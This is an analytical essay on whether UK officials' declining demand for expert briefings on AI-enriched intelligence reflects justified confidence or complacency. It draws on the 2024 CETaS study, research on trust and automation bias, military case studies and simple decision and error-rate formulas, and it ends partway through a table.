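# Declining demand for assurance about AI-enriched intelligence: justified confidence or over-trust

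## Expert briefings on AI-enriched intelligence, and the prediction that they will become unnecessary

AI-enriched intelligence is intelligence that comes wholly or partly from machine learning, including the large language models behind chatbots. The ministers and senior officials who act on it did not build the systems and do not write the assessments, so they depend on other people for assurance, meaning evidence that a system performs well enough, and securely enough, for the particular use. One way to provide assurance is an expert briefing, in which a specialist meets the decision-maker shortly before a decision and explains how well the AI system performs and what its limits are.

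Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, recommended that the UK government offer briefings of this kind before high-stakes national security decisions. They wrote for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which writes intelligence assessments for the prime minister, and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work. Hughes and colleagues also predicted that decision-makers might want less assurance as they grew more comfortable with AI-enriched intelligence, and that the briefings might eventually become unnecessary.

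Whether a decline in demand for assurance would be good news depends on its cause. Decision-makers might ask for less assurance because they had correctly learned how reliable the systems are. They might also ask for less because they had got used to the systems and checked them less than the stakes warrant, which psychologists call complacency. In either case, an observer would see fewer questions and fewer requests for briefings.

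### How intelligence reaches a decision-maker

Hughes and colleagues simplify British intelligence work into four functions: tasking, in which government sets out what it needs to know; collection; all-source analysis and assessment; and dissemination of the finished product. In practice, all four run at once. The UK government's *National intelligence machinery* puts three agencies at the core, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), GCHQ and the Security Service (MI5), with Defence Intelligence and the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre alongside them. The Joint Intelligence Committee, supported by the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), assesses the raw material and presents the result to ministers.

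"All-source" means that the assessors use every available source, from secret reports to newspapers, think tanks and the knowledge of diplomats. The Joint Intelligence Organisation compares analysis to finding jigsaw pieces and fitting them together, and assessment to understanding the whole picture when some pieces are missing. Its staff usually write the assessment, which senior representatives from across government then review and endorse in the committee.

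Ministers therefore receive a set of judgements at some distance from the evidence. Two devices convey the remaining uncertainty. The first is the Probability Yardstick, a fixed vocabulary for likelihood, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out as follows.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
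| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the evidence allows. The second device is the Analytical Confidence Rating, which is high, moderate or low and describes how well founded the judgement is. Analysts base it on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A written statement then explains where the uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. In an invented example, a minister might read that a foreign state is highly likely to have paid for a run of false election videos, and that the analysts have low confidence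 in this judgement because nearly all of it rests on one source. The minister can then see both the odds, from the yardstick term "highly likely", and how easily they could change, from the confidence rating.

An AI system can enter this process at collection or assessment, and it adds uncertainty of its own. Its outputs are probabilities, and it can behave unpredictably on data unlike its training data. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine learning models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases. To convey this uncertainty, they propose that the analyst start with several technical measures, including error rates, the origin of the training data, precision (the share of the system's alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it catches). The analyst would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and then combine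 them into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would influence the choice of yardstick term and the wording of the confidence statement.

The decision-maker would normally see only the end result of this process. Officials want it that way, and one interviewee held that a report that demands any skill or interpretation of its reader "has gone wrong". That rule is reasonable for people with very little time, but a reader who sees only one phrase has to trust a good deal of earlier work. Assurance could justify that trust.

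British officials have a particular reason to worry about caveats being lost as intelligence is passed up to decision-makers. Two inquiries, Lord Butler's in 2004 and Sir John Chilcot's, which reported in 2016, examined the intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), its response to Butler, quotes his conclusion that the public dossier of September 2002 did not make the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. He also concluded that publishing the dossier in the committee's name had put more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear". Chilcot found that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with a certainty that the evidence did not justify. According to Prendergast's summary in the Spectator, Chilcot also found that nobody had challenged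 the flawed assessments, though somebody should have. After Butler, the government created a professional head for intelligence analysts and circulated a confidential guide that reminded readers of what intelligence cannot do. In evidence that appears in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a witness told Chilcot's inquiry that the front page of every assessment since then had carried a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. An expert briefing would serve roughly the same purpose for an AI system, by explaining its strengths and weaknesses.

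### The 2024 study

From June 2023 to January 2024, Hughes and colleagues reviewed the literature, consulted a few experts from universities and industry, and held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other government officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise (a simulation that participants talk through) with 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies on 24 January 2024.

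The scenario concerned election security. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine learning classifier, a system that sorts material into categories. The researchers had invented both the classifier and its outputs, but kept the classifier technically plausible. They mainly wanted to find out how much technical detail decision-makers need before they will trust AI-enriched intelligence in a high-stakes decision.

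The officials gave AI-enriched insights much more scrutiny than other intelligence typically gets, and they wanted more assurance than usual before they would feel comfortable acting. All of them disliked the uncertainty that comes with a model whose workings people cannot interpret, and they asked for corroboration from open or secret sources that people can interpret. A minority also asked for technical details, such as the system's past use and how its models were trained and evaluated.

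They also generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify that something had happened than to establish why. They therefore considered AI-enriched intelligence sufficient for opening an investigation or deciding where to look next, but not for justifying high-stakes action on its own. Few analysts would disagree. When a classifier flags a cluster of suspicious accounts, someone can check its performance against examples, but explaining who set up the accounts and why requires evidence that the classifier was not given.

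Participants' technical knowledge varied widely. Those with expertise led the discussion, and the rest found themselves excluded from parts of it. One participant explained that they knew very little about AI and "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Another said they could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". Participants considered the technical specialist in the room essential and said they would have liked a briefing beforehand. The paper suggests that the problem extends beyond this group, citing the Covid-19 Inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs.

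The first of those two remarks bears on what a later fall in demand would mean. That official's difficulty was with AI in general. A few years of ordinary chatbot use might well resolve it, and the official would then feel able to decide while knowing no more than before about the particular classifier. The second official wanted to know about the model itself, which general familiarity with AI would not teach them.

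The paper warns that participants in the exercise may have shown the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour that comes from knowing one is being observed. It does not say how the effect would have changed their behaviour. It would probably have made them more cautious, since senior officials have every reason to look careful in front of colleagues and researchers. If so, the exercise overstated how much assurance the same people would seek on a busy working day. The design also encouraged caution by putting the AI system at the centre of the discussion, when in real life it might be one line in a long document.

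The classifier was also fictitious and had no track record, so heavy questioning was the right response. The exercise provides a fair amount of evidence about how 16 officials treat an unfamiliar and unproven system, but none about how they would treat one that had worked well for three years, which is the situation the prediction concerns.

### Recommendation 5 and the prediction

The study ends with six recommendations. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post that grew out of the response to Butler, should write guidance on how to express uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence and when an assessment should disclose that AI was used. Assessments should stay readable for people without technical training, with more detail available on request. The UK's Intelligence Assessment Academy should work out what training analysts need. Decision-makers and their staff should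 receive basic training on AI and how assurance works. The sixth recommendation is a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, which might in time replace part of what briefings do.

The fifth recommendation is that short, optional briefings should be held immediately before decision-making sessions in which AI-enriched intelligence underpins a "load-bearing" decision, such as whether to authorise military activity. A specialist would explain the key technical details and limitations and give decision-makers a chance to consider the confidence ratings in advance. The JIO would coordinate the sessions with the National Security Secretariat, whose staff, according to the UK government, support the National Security Council and oversee crisis response. The experts would come from the network of departmental chief scientific advisers and from scientific advisory councils.

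Hughes and colleagues want government to continually assess the need for briefings, because as decision-makers become more comfortable "the level of desired assurance may reduce", and the briefings "may eventually become unnecessary". Elsewhere, they suggest that officials' insistence on corroboration for the outputs of "black box" systems may change as they become more familiar with AI, and that the demand for assurance may "naturally reduce" as AI becomes more widely used in daily life.

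The paper does not test the prediction that expert briefings will become unnecessary. It measured demand for assurance once, in one group, with one scenario. Showing a decline would require a second measurement, and even suggesting one would require at least a comparison between officials who were used to AI-enriched intelligence and officials who were not. The paper reports neither. Its most relevant evidence points, if anything, the other way. Officials at every level of technical expertise required a high level of assurance, and some demanded much more detail about the system than others could readily interpret. This hardly refutes the prediction, because expertise is different from familiarity, but it does suggest that people who understand AI better do not necessarily ask for less assurance.

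In all three passages, the predicted cause of the fall in demand is comfort or familiarity. None of them gives proven reliability as the reason, although it may have been assumed. A permanent secretary who uses a chatbot every day to summarise correspondence learns something about chatbots but almost nothing about a classifier that attributes election interference to foreign states. If that sort of familiarity drives the decline, demand could fall without any new evidence about the system in question.

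The prediction is hedged with two "mays", and the paper never proposes withdrawing the briefings on a fixed date. Its position on trust is less settled. One research question asks how to achieve "the appropriate level" of trust and confidence, which allows for the possibility that some decision-makers trust a system too much. The fourth recommendation, on teaching for decision-makers, aims simply to build trust. One interviewee also worried that detailed information about a tool might lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources. If so, a briefing meant to explain a system's limits could instead raise trust in it.

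Because the briefings are optional, someone could measure demand fairly easily by logging who accepts and who declines. The counts would be hard to interpret, though, because a minister may decline for lack of time or because the last briefing was dull. The decision-makers who decline will also tend to be those who already feel comfortable with AI-enriched intelligence, so an optional scheme may first lose the people whom nobody has checked for over-trust, meaning trust that exceeds what the system has demonstrated.

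### What has happened since April 2024

The UK government published its reaction on the day the study came out. In a news story of 23 April 2024, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider the findings" but did not accept or reject any particular recommendation.

Eleven months later, on 24 March 2025, the government published two documents that might have answered the first recommendation, but neither mentions AI. One explains the yardstick and the confidence ratings. The other is the Common Analytical Standards from PHIA (2025), which require assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. No later public guidance has been found on how British analysts should tell decision-makers about the use of AI, though classified guidance may well exist.

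PHIA's standards say that analysts should record any methods or techniques they use, for the audit trail, and that they "may" refer to them in the product. Participants in the 2024 study generally agreed that in most cases the final product need only say that AI had played a part, and according to the study, not every use needs a label. Decision-makers who do not know that a judgement rests on an AI system have no reason to ask for a briefing about it. Demand for briefings could therefore fall because the use of AI had become less visible to decision-makers, even if they had become neither more confident nor more careless.

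The exercise of January 2024 is the only published measurement of demand for assurance found so far, though a parliamentary report or an internal survey could contain another. The public documents do not show whether the JIO and the National Security Secretariat have ever held a briefing of the kind the study recommended. For now, there is no public evidence that demand for assurance in the UK has either fallen or held steady.

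The clearest public signs of change come from the United States and concern supply. On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, described the agency's plans at an event on AI and the intelligence community. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for analysts to review. He said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

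Accounts of that first report differ on human involvement, the point that matters most for assurance. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the AI wrote it with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate the report. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, a near-identical version of the Defense One story, adds that humans would remain in the loop, but that remark is about the planned coworkers. Nobody has published the report's subject or readership, or said whether its readers knew how it was produced. According to Semafor, the agency plans to put the coworkers in all of its analytic platforms on a two-year timetable.

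Ellis was talking about what the CIA will produce, and the coverage of his speech contains nothing on how much assurance American decision-makers want. If British agencies follow a similar path, though, the British recommendation will become somewhat harder to carry out. The 2024 exercise imagined a single classifier whose output fed into an assessment that people then wrote. Once an AI system drafts key judgements for every analyst, nearly every product will count as AI-enriched, and a briefing before each major decision that relies on it will become routine rather than occasional. Busy officials might drop the briefings simply because they take too much time, regardless of how much they trust the systems.

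## Trust, complacency and automation bias: what each term means

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish between trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will perform well. Reliance is a behaviour, the use of the system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it actually performs.

### Trust and reliance

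Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on trust from fields including neurology and organisational theory. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A minister who authorises military action on the strength of an assessment is in that position. Some writers object that nobody can trust a machine, because trust involves a view of the other party's motives and a machine has none. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study of military command for the Royal United Services Institute, leave out motives and require only positive expectations of how the system will behave.

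Lee and See treat trust as the middle step in a sequence they take from social psychology. Information about a system produces beliefs, beliefs produce trust, trust produces an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Any step can fail to lead to the next. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

People also rely on systems that they do not trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour well but preferred to use them because this made their decisions less risky for them personally and professionally. A minister might similarly act on an AI-enriched assessment because they could point to the document if things went wrong. The number of questions officials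 ask about an assessment is therefore poor evidence of whether they trust it.

Asking people about their attitudes can also be misleading. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 per cent of a system's failures in one condition, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers.

### Calibrated trust and over-trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Over-trust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See link over-trust to misuse, which is relying on a system more than it merits, and distrust to disuse, which is rejecting a system that would have helped. A rise in trust therefore improves calibration when an official has been needlessly suspicious, but worsens it when the official's trust already matches or exceeds what the system can do.

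An official can have about the right amount of trust in AI on average and still misjudge particular systems. Lee and See call how precisely trust reflects differences in capability its resolution. Someone equally comfortable with a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time and one that is right 70 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust depends on which function a system is performing. The officials in the 2024 exercise showed some functional specificity, since they trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as capability changes over time. It would matter if a foreign state changed its methods and a classifier's training data became out of date as a result.

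Justified confidence is trust that matches the system's demonstrated reliability for the kind of question in hand, not just its average reliability. Everyday familiarity with AI does not supply this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites research in which drivers who began with a more capable automated driving system tended to carry their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. It also reports that people who know nothing about a technology may fear and reject it, while people with a little familiarity may become overconfident. None of this research involved ministers, but if they follow the same pattern, the risk of over-trust would be greatest soon after they stopped being nervous, when their requests for briefings would also be likely to fall.

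Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). They note that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile. Pilots and machine operators regularly see performance for themselves, but a minister seldom does, because it may take years to establish whether a foreign state really ran a set of false accounts, and the truth may never be established. Much of a minister's trust must therefore come second-hand, from the system's reputation and the people who vouch for it. That can be reasonable. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Balis and O'Neill similarly expect that, as AI matures, people will trust the provider of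 a system as well as the system itself.

An expert briefing is one way to tell the minister what they cannot observe, but it may not lower trust that is too high. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, explaining why an automated aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though they had been told that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Presumably an error seems less alarming once someone has explained it.

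### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a system's output, or lack of output, instead of weighing the other available evidence. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues developed the idea in studies of airline pilots. In their 1998 definition, people with this bias use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). The definition covers two kinds of error.

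An error of commission occurs when someone follows a wrong cue even though other information could have exposed it. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine during a fire. The cockpit instruments showed that it was the wrong engine, but 75 per cent of the pilots shut it down, compared with 25 per cent of pilots who used a traditional checklist.

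An error of omission occurs when someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

Omission is the harder of the two for a briefing scheme to address. The 2024 recommendation calls for a briefing when AI-enriched intelligence underpins an important decision. If a classifier misses a campaign of election interference, there may be no assessment, no decision and therefore no briefing at which a specialist could explain how often the classifier misses things. A minister would have to ask for assurance without any output from the system to prompt the request.

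Both errors count as bias only if contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues take this to mean information that a person with the expertise the role requires could have recognised as contradictory with enough mental effort. It excludes evidence that would take unreasonable work to obtain. A pilot can see an altimeter, but a minister who receives one phrase from the Probability Yardstick may have nothing comparable. In that case, if the phrase is wrong because a classifier was wrong, the minister has been misled without being biased. The analyst who had a conflicting report may well have been biased. The term applies to the minister when something in the document or the meeting counts against the judgement, such as a low confidence rating, a dissenting source or a specialist's warning.

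### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the system without consulting the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as undue deference to the machine.

Their example of the weak form is a study of 120 final-year medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated computer system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice from the system increased errors of commission by 65.8 per cent and errors of omission by 33.3 per cent, compared with prescribing without advice. Students made the errors of commission partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice.

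Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own earlier judgement. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 cases, about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, as strong automation bias.

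They consider the objection that such deference may be rational, since an unsure expert who has seen the system do well has a reason to follow it. They reply that calibration concerns the match between trust and the system's capability, so the user's confidence in their own view does not settle whether trust is calibrated. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is creditworthy but is not very confident. The officer knows that the scoring system's data underrepresent people with irregular income, such as this applicant, but accepts its high-risk rating because the system has generally worked well. The officer has therefore ignored a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

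The loan officer is a good example of strong automation bias, but the pathologists are a weaker one. They deferred to the system in all 67 cases, and Jovchevski and colleagues call this bias only where the system was wrong. A pathologist deciding a case cannot yet know whether the system is wrong. A fairer test would be whether deferring was a good policy given what the pathologist knew about the system. By a simple count it was a slightly bad policy, with 38 losses and 29 gains, though the count ignores the size of the errors.

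Better evidence comes from a game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe. Participants judged whether another player would cooperate and then received advice. Among those who had thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent of the control group chose to cooperate, compared with 44 per cent of those given encouragement to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Participants could not tell from the label alone how accurate the advice was. Kahn and colleagues give an example from outside the laboratory, the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. It was not an AI system, but people accepted its figures despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

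A count of briefings could help detect the weak form but not the strong form. The count would fall if an official stopped asking about a system's limits, which risks the weak form. It would not change if the official attended every briefing, heard that the classifier performs badly on this kind of material and acted on its output anyway, which is the strong form.

Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), observed that earlier work had usually treated the two separately, and they proposed a single model for both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice, which makes complacency resemble omission. It is clearer to use complacency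 for how much someone checks and automation bias for how they reach a particular decision. Under these definitions, an official can be complacent for a year without making an error if the system happens to be right.

### Algorithm aversion

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a system's advice when the evidence favours following it. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), whom Jovchevski and colleagues cite, documented people who avoided or overrode an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed human judgement. In an older example that Lee and See mention, some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

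Heavy demand for assurance can reflect excessive distrust. A permanent secretary who remembers one embarrassing error may ask for a third briefing on a system that has since outperformed every alternative, delaying the decision. If a better understanding of the system's record later reduced this distrust, requests for assurance would fall and decisions would improve.

### When less checking is complacency

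Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Experimenters have often measured it more simply, by whether people notice fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it themselves. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

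Their argument starts from the fact that a person with several things to watch cannot watch all of them all the time. Even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. Suppose an analyst oversees ten automated feeds and glances at one each minute, returning to each feed every ten minutes. The analyst will miss four out of five faults that last two minutes, but if this schedule is the best available, he or she has done nothing wrong. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency unless an observer can also show that the person checked less often than the optimal rate.

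Likewise, a year without a missed error does not show that anyone checked enough, because there may have been no errors to miss.

Finding the optimal rate of checking requires some account of the downsides of each rate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to the way participants divide their attention, so that researchers can compare what people did with the pattern that has the lowest penalty. In that simulation, the optimal pattern of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This will not hold for every task, and reliability plainly matters for expert briefings.

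A simple rule for briefings follows from comparing expected losses. Let p be the chance that the AI-enriched intelligence contains a material error, d the chance that a briefing would reveal the error, L the loss if officials act on it, and c the cost of the briefing, including the officials' time. Without a briefing, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the government pays c. The briefing is worth holding when the saving exceeds the cost:

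p × d × L > c

The table shows this calculation for d = 0.4 and c = 5. The figures are invented, and L and c can be in any unit as long as both use the same one.

| Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | p × d × L | Cost (c) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | Hold the briefing |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 4 | 5 | Stop |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 40 | 5 | Hold the briefing |

An official might ask for briefings when the chance of error is 5 per cent and stop asking once it has fallen to 1 per cent. This is justified for decisions with a potential loss of 1,000, because briefings stop being worthwhile once the chance of error falls below 1.25 per cent. If the official also skips briefings for decisions with a potential loss of 10,000, where the threshold is 0.125 per cent, the same behaviour with the same system is complacent. A fall in checking therefore doesn't show whether an official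 is complacent or justifiably confident unless we also know how reliable the system is and what is at stake.

The rule assumes that discovering an error averts the whole loss, which is too optimistic if officials hear the warning and proceed anyway. The value of p has to be the error rate for this kind of question, which may be far higher than the system's overall rate. Nobody can precisely estimate the loss from a mistaken military strike, so the rule is more useful for seeing whether a change strengthens or weakens the case for checking than for deciding whether a check is worthwhile.

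It also leaves out the harm a briefing can do by encouraging algorithm aversion. Suppose that, when the intelligence is sound, a briefing has a 2 per cent chance of frightening officials into rejecting it, at a loss of 500. With p at 0.05, this subtracts 0.95 × 0.02 × 500, or 9.5, from the benefit of 20 in the first row of the table. The remaining 10.5 still exceeds the cost of 5. If the chance were 4 per cent, the remainder would be 1, and the government would do better without the briefing. The briefing's value therefore depends heavily on how well the specialist can raise doubts about unsound intelligence without discrediting sound intelligence.

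People may still monitor a machine when justified confidence in it has removed the need to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy pilots, who must keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy still instructs them to "closely monitor" the launch.

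### Three military cases

The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are a standard example of automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as threats and shot them down, killing three aircrew. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating procedures. The Army preferred to run the system in automatic mode, its training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, which was an error of commission. When a battery fires automatically, the important human decision is the earlier one to select that mode.

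It is harder to say whether the bias was weak or strong. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of operators who had learned to trust the system "without question", which suggests that they did not look for contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues, relying on a 2004 paper by Mary Cummings, report that operators complied although they had seen that some displays were wrong, which suggests the strong form. Each account may be true of different operators. The crews may also have had too little time to verify anything. If so, by the test that Jovchevski and colleagues propose, the contrary evidence was not really accessible and the main fault lay with the procedures.

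The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite error. On 3 July 1988 the ship, which carried the Navy's Aegis air defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis worked correctly and showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

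Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against automation and connect it with a Navy culture that favours human judgement. The evidence for that connection is weak, because the training manual they quote on the fallibility of Aegis equipment dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. They also say that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, and people cannot reject advice they have not taken in. "Algorithm aversion" is therefore probably the wrong label. Stress and expectation may explain why the crew failed to rely on a system that was right, without any distrust of the machine. A minister who expects a particular answer could misread a sound assessment in much the same way.

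In the third case, from 1973, Israeli military intelligence had secret listening devices in Egypt, which it called "special means of collection", that were supposed to give warning of war. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, did not fully activate them in the days before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, but let the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, believe they were working. Dayan and Elazar heard of no warning from the devices and took this as a reason to think war was unlikely. Zeira contested the blame he later received, and parts of the story remain in dispute.

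People operated these devices, so the case counts as automation bias only by analogy, as an error of omission. It also differs from ordinary over-trust, because Dayan and Elazar may have judged quite accurately what the devices could do when they were on. If Bar-Joseph is right, they wrongly believed the devices were on because the person responsible had misled them. Neither more experience with the system nor a briefing from Zeira would have corrected that belief. In the rule, d is close to zero when the person giving the briefing conceals the problem, so the experts who provide assurance need to be independent of the people who run the system.

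## The argument that falling demand for assurance is justified, premise by premise

Someone who welcomes a decline in demand for assurance does not have to claim that comfort is evidence. They can claim that comfort follows evidence, so that officials who ask fewer questions have mostly had their questions answered. Hughes and colleagues do not set out such an argument, but it is possible to build one for them from four premises:

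1. Officials began by asking more of AI than they ask of other sources.
2. By using AI-enriched intelligence, they find out how reliable it is.
3. The reliability they have seen carries over to the next decision.
4. Analysts and accreditors still check the system, so the official does not need to.

If all of this is true, an official who stops asking for briefings gives up a check that is no longer worth the effort. The claim about analysts and accreditors might justify the decline by itself, because an official who knows nothing about a system can reasonably rely on it if competent people have tested it for the purpose. The two claims about experience support the decline only if both are true, because a track record helps only if it is accurate and relevant to the next case.

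### Officials began by asking more of AI than of other sources

The 2024 exercise directly supports this premise. If officials later came to treat AI like everything else, that would look like a return to normal.

But the exercise shows only that officials treated two kinds of source differently, not which treatment was right. The fall in demand is harmless only if they started by asking for more assurance than the AI system warranted. Nobody has measured how much it warranted, and the system in the exercise had no track record. The normal level of scrutiny may also be too low. The assessments of Iraq's weapons did not use machine learning, and by Chilcot's account too few people challenged them.

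Officials may also ask little about other sources because someone else has already checked them. Hughes and colleagues report that the work behind an ordinary assessment includes validating sources, challenging drafts and controlling quality. They also report that, when they wrote, the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems and no process for accrediting them. Officials' extra questions about AI may therefore have made up for missing checks. If so, demand should fall only as equivalent checks are introduced.

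The premise does hold for explanations that officials need only once. An official who learned in January what a false positive is, and how a classifier turns social media posts into a probability, does not need to hear it again in March. Requests for these explanations should fall even if the system never improves. The premise does not hold for the error rate of the current version on the current kind of question, because last year's answer may be out of date. Each new minister will also need the general explanations.

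### Use shows officials how reliable the system is

People can learn a lot from experience when they soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters and bridge players, for example, are very good at judging how likely they are to be correct. Officials who read intelligence assessments rarely get feedback that good. Many judgements are never shown to be right or wrong, and acting on a judgement can destroy the evidence that would have settled it.

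Suppose a classifier detects signs of a plan to interfere in an election, and the government warns the social media companies and expels two diplomats. The election passes quietly. This could mean that the warning was right and the response worked, or that there was never a plan. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty in self-driving cars. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, this does not show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. They have sensor logs to work from, but nobody can rerun an election to check whether the response was needed.

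Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with coarse records. They find that a log that counts failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. An official's memory is coarser still, because it doesn't include the campaigns that a classifier missed. An official may therefore learn something about the system's precision from personal experience, but almost nothing about its recall.

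Even perfect feedback would prove less than people tend to expect. If the chance of an error on each use is p, and the uses are independent, the chance of n correct uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper bound on the error rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true error rate were higher than this, a record with no errors would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might take a complication rate of zero as proof of safety. The rule needs about 30 observations, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, so smaller samples require the exact formula.

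The bound is deliberately cautious. An official who wants a best guess instead could use a formula from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). For someone who starts with no prior view, the expected chance of success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the expected chance of error is 1/(n + 2).

| Uses known to be correct | 95% upper bound on error rate | Expected error rate, starting from no view |
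|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 6% | 1.9% |
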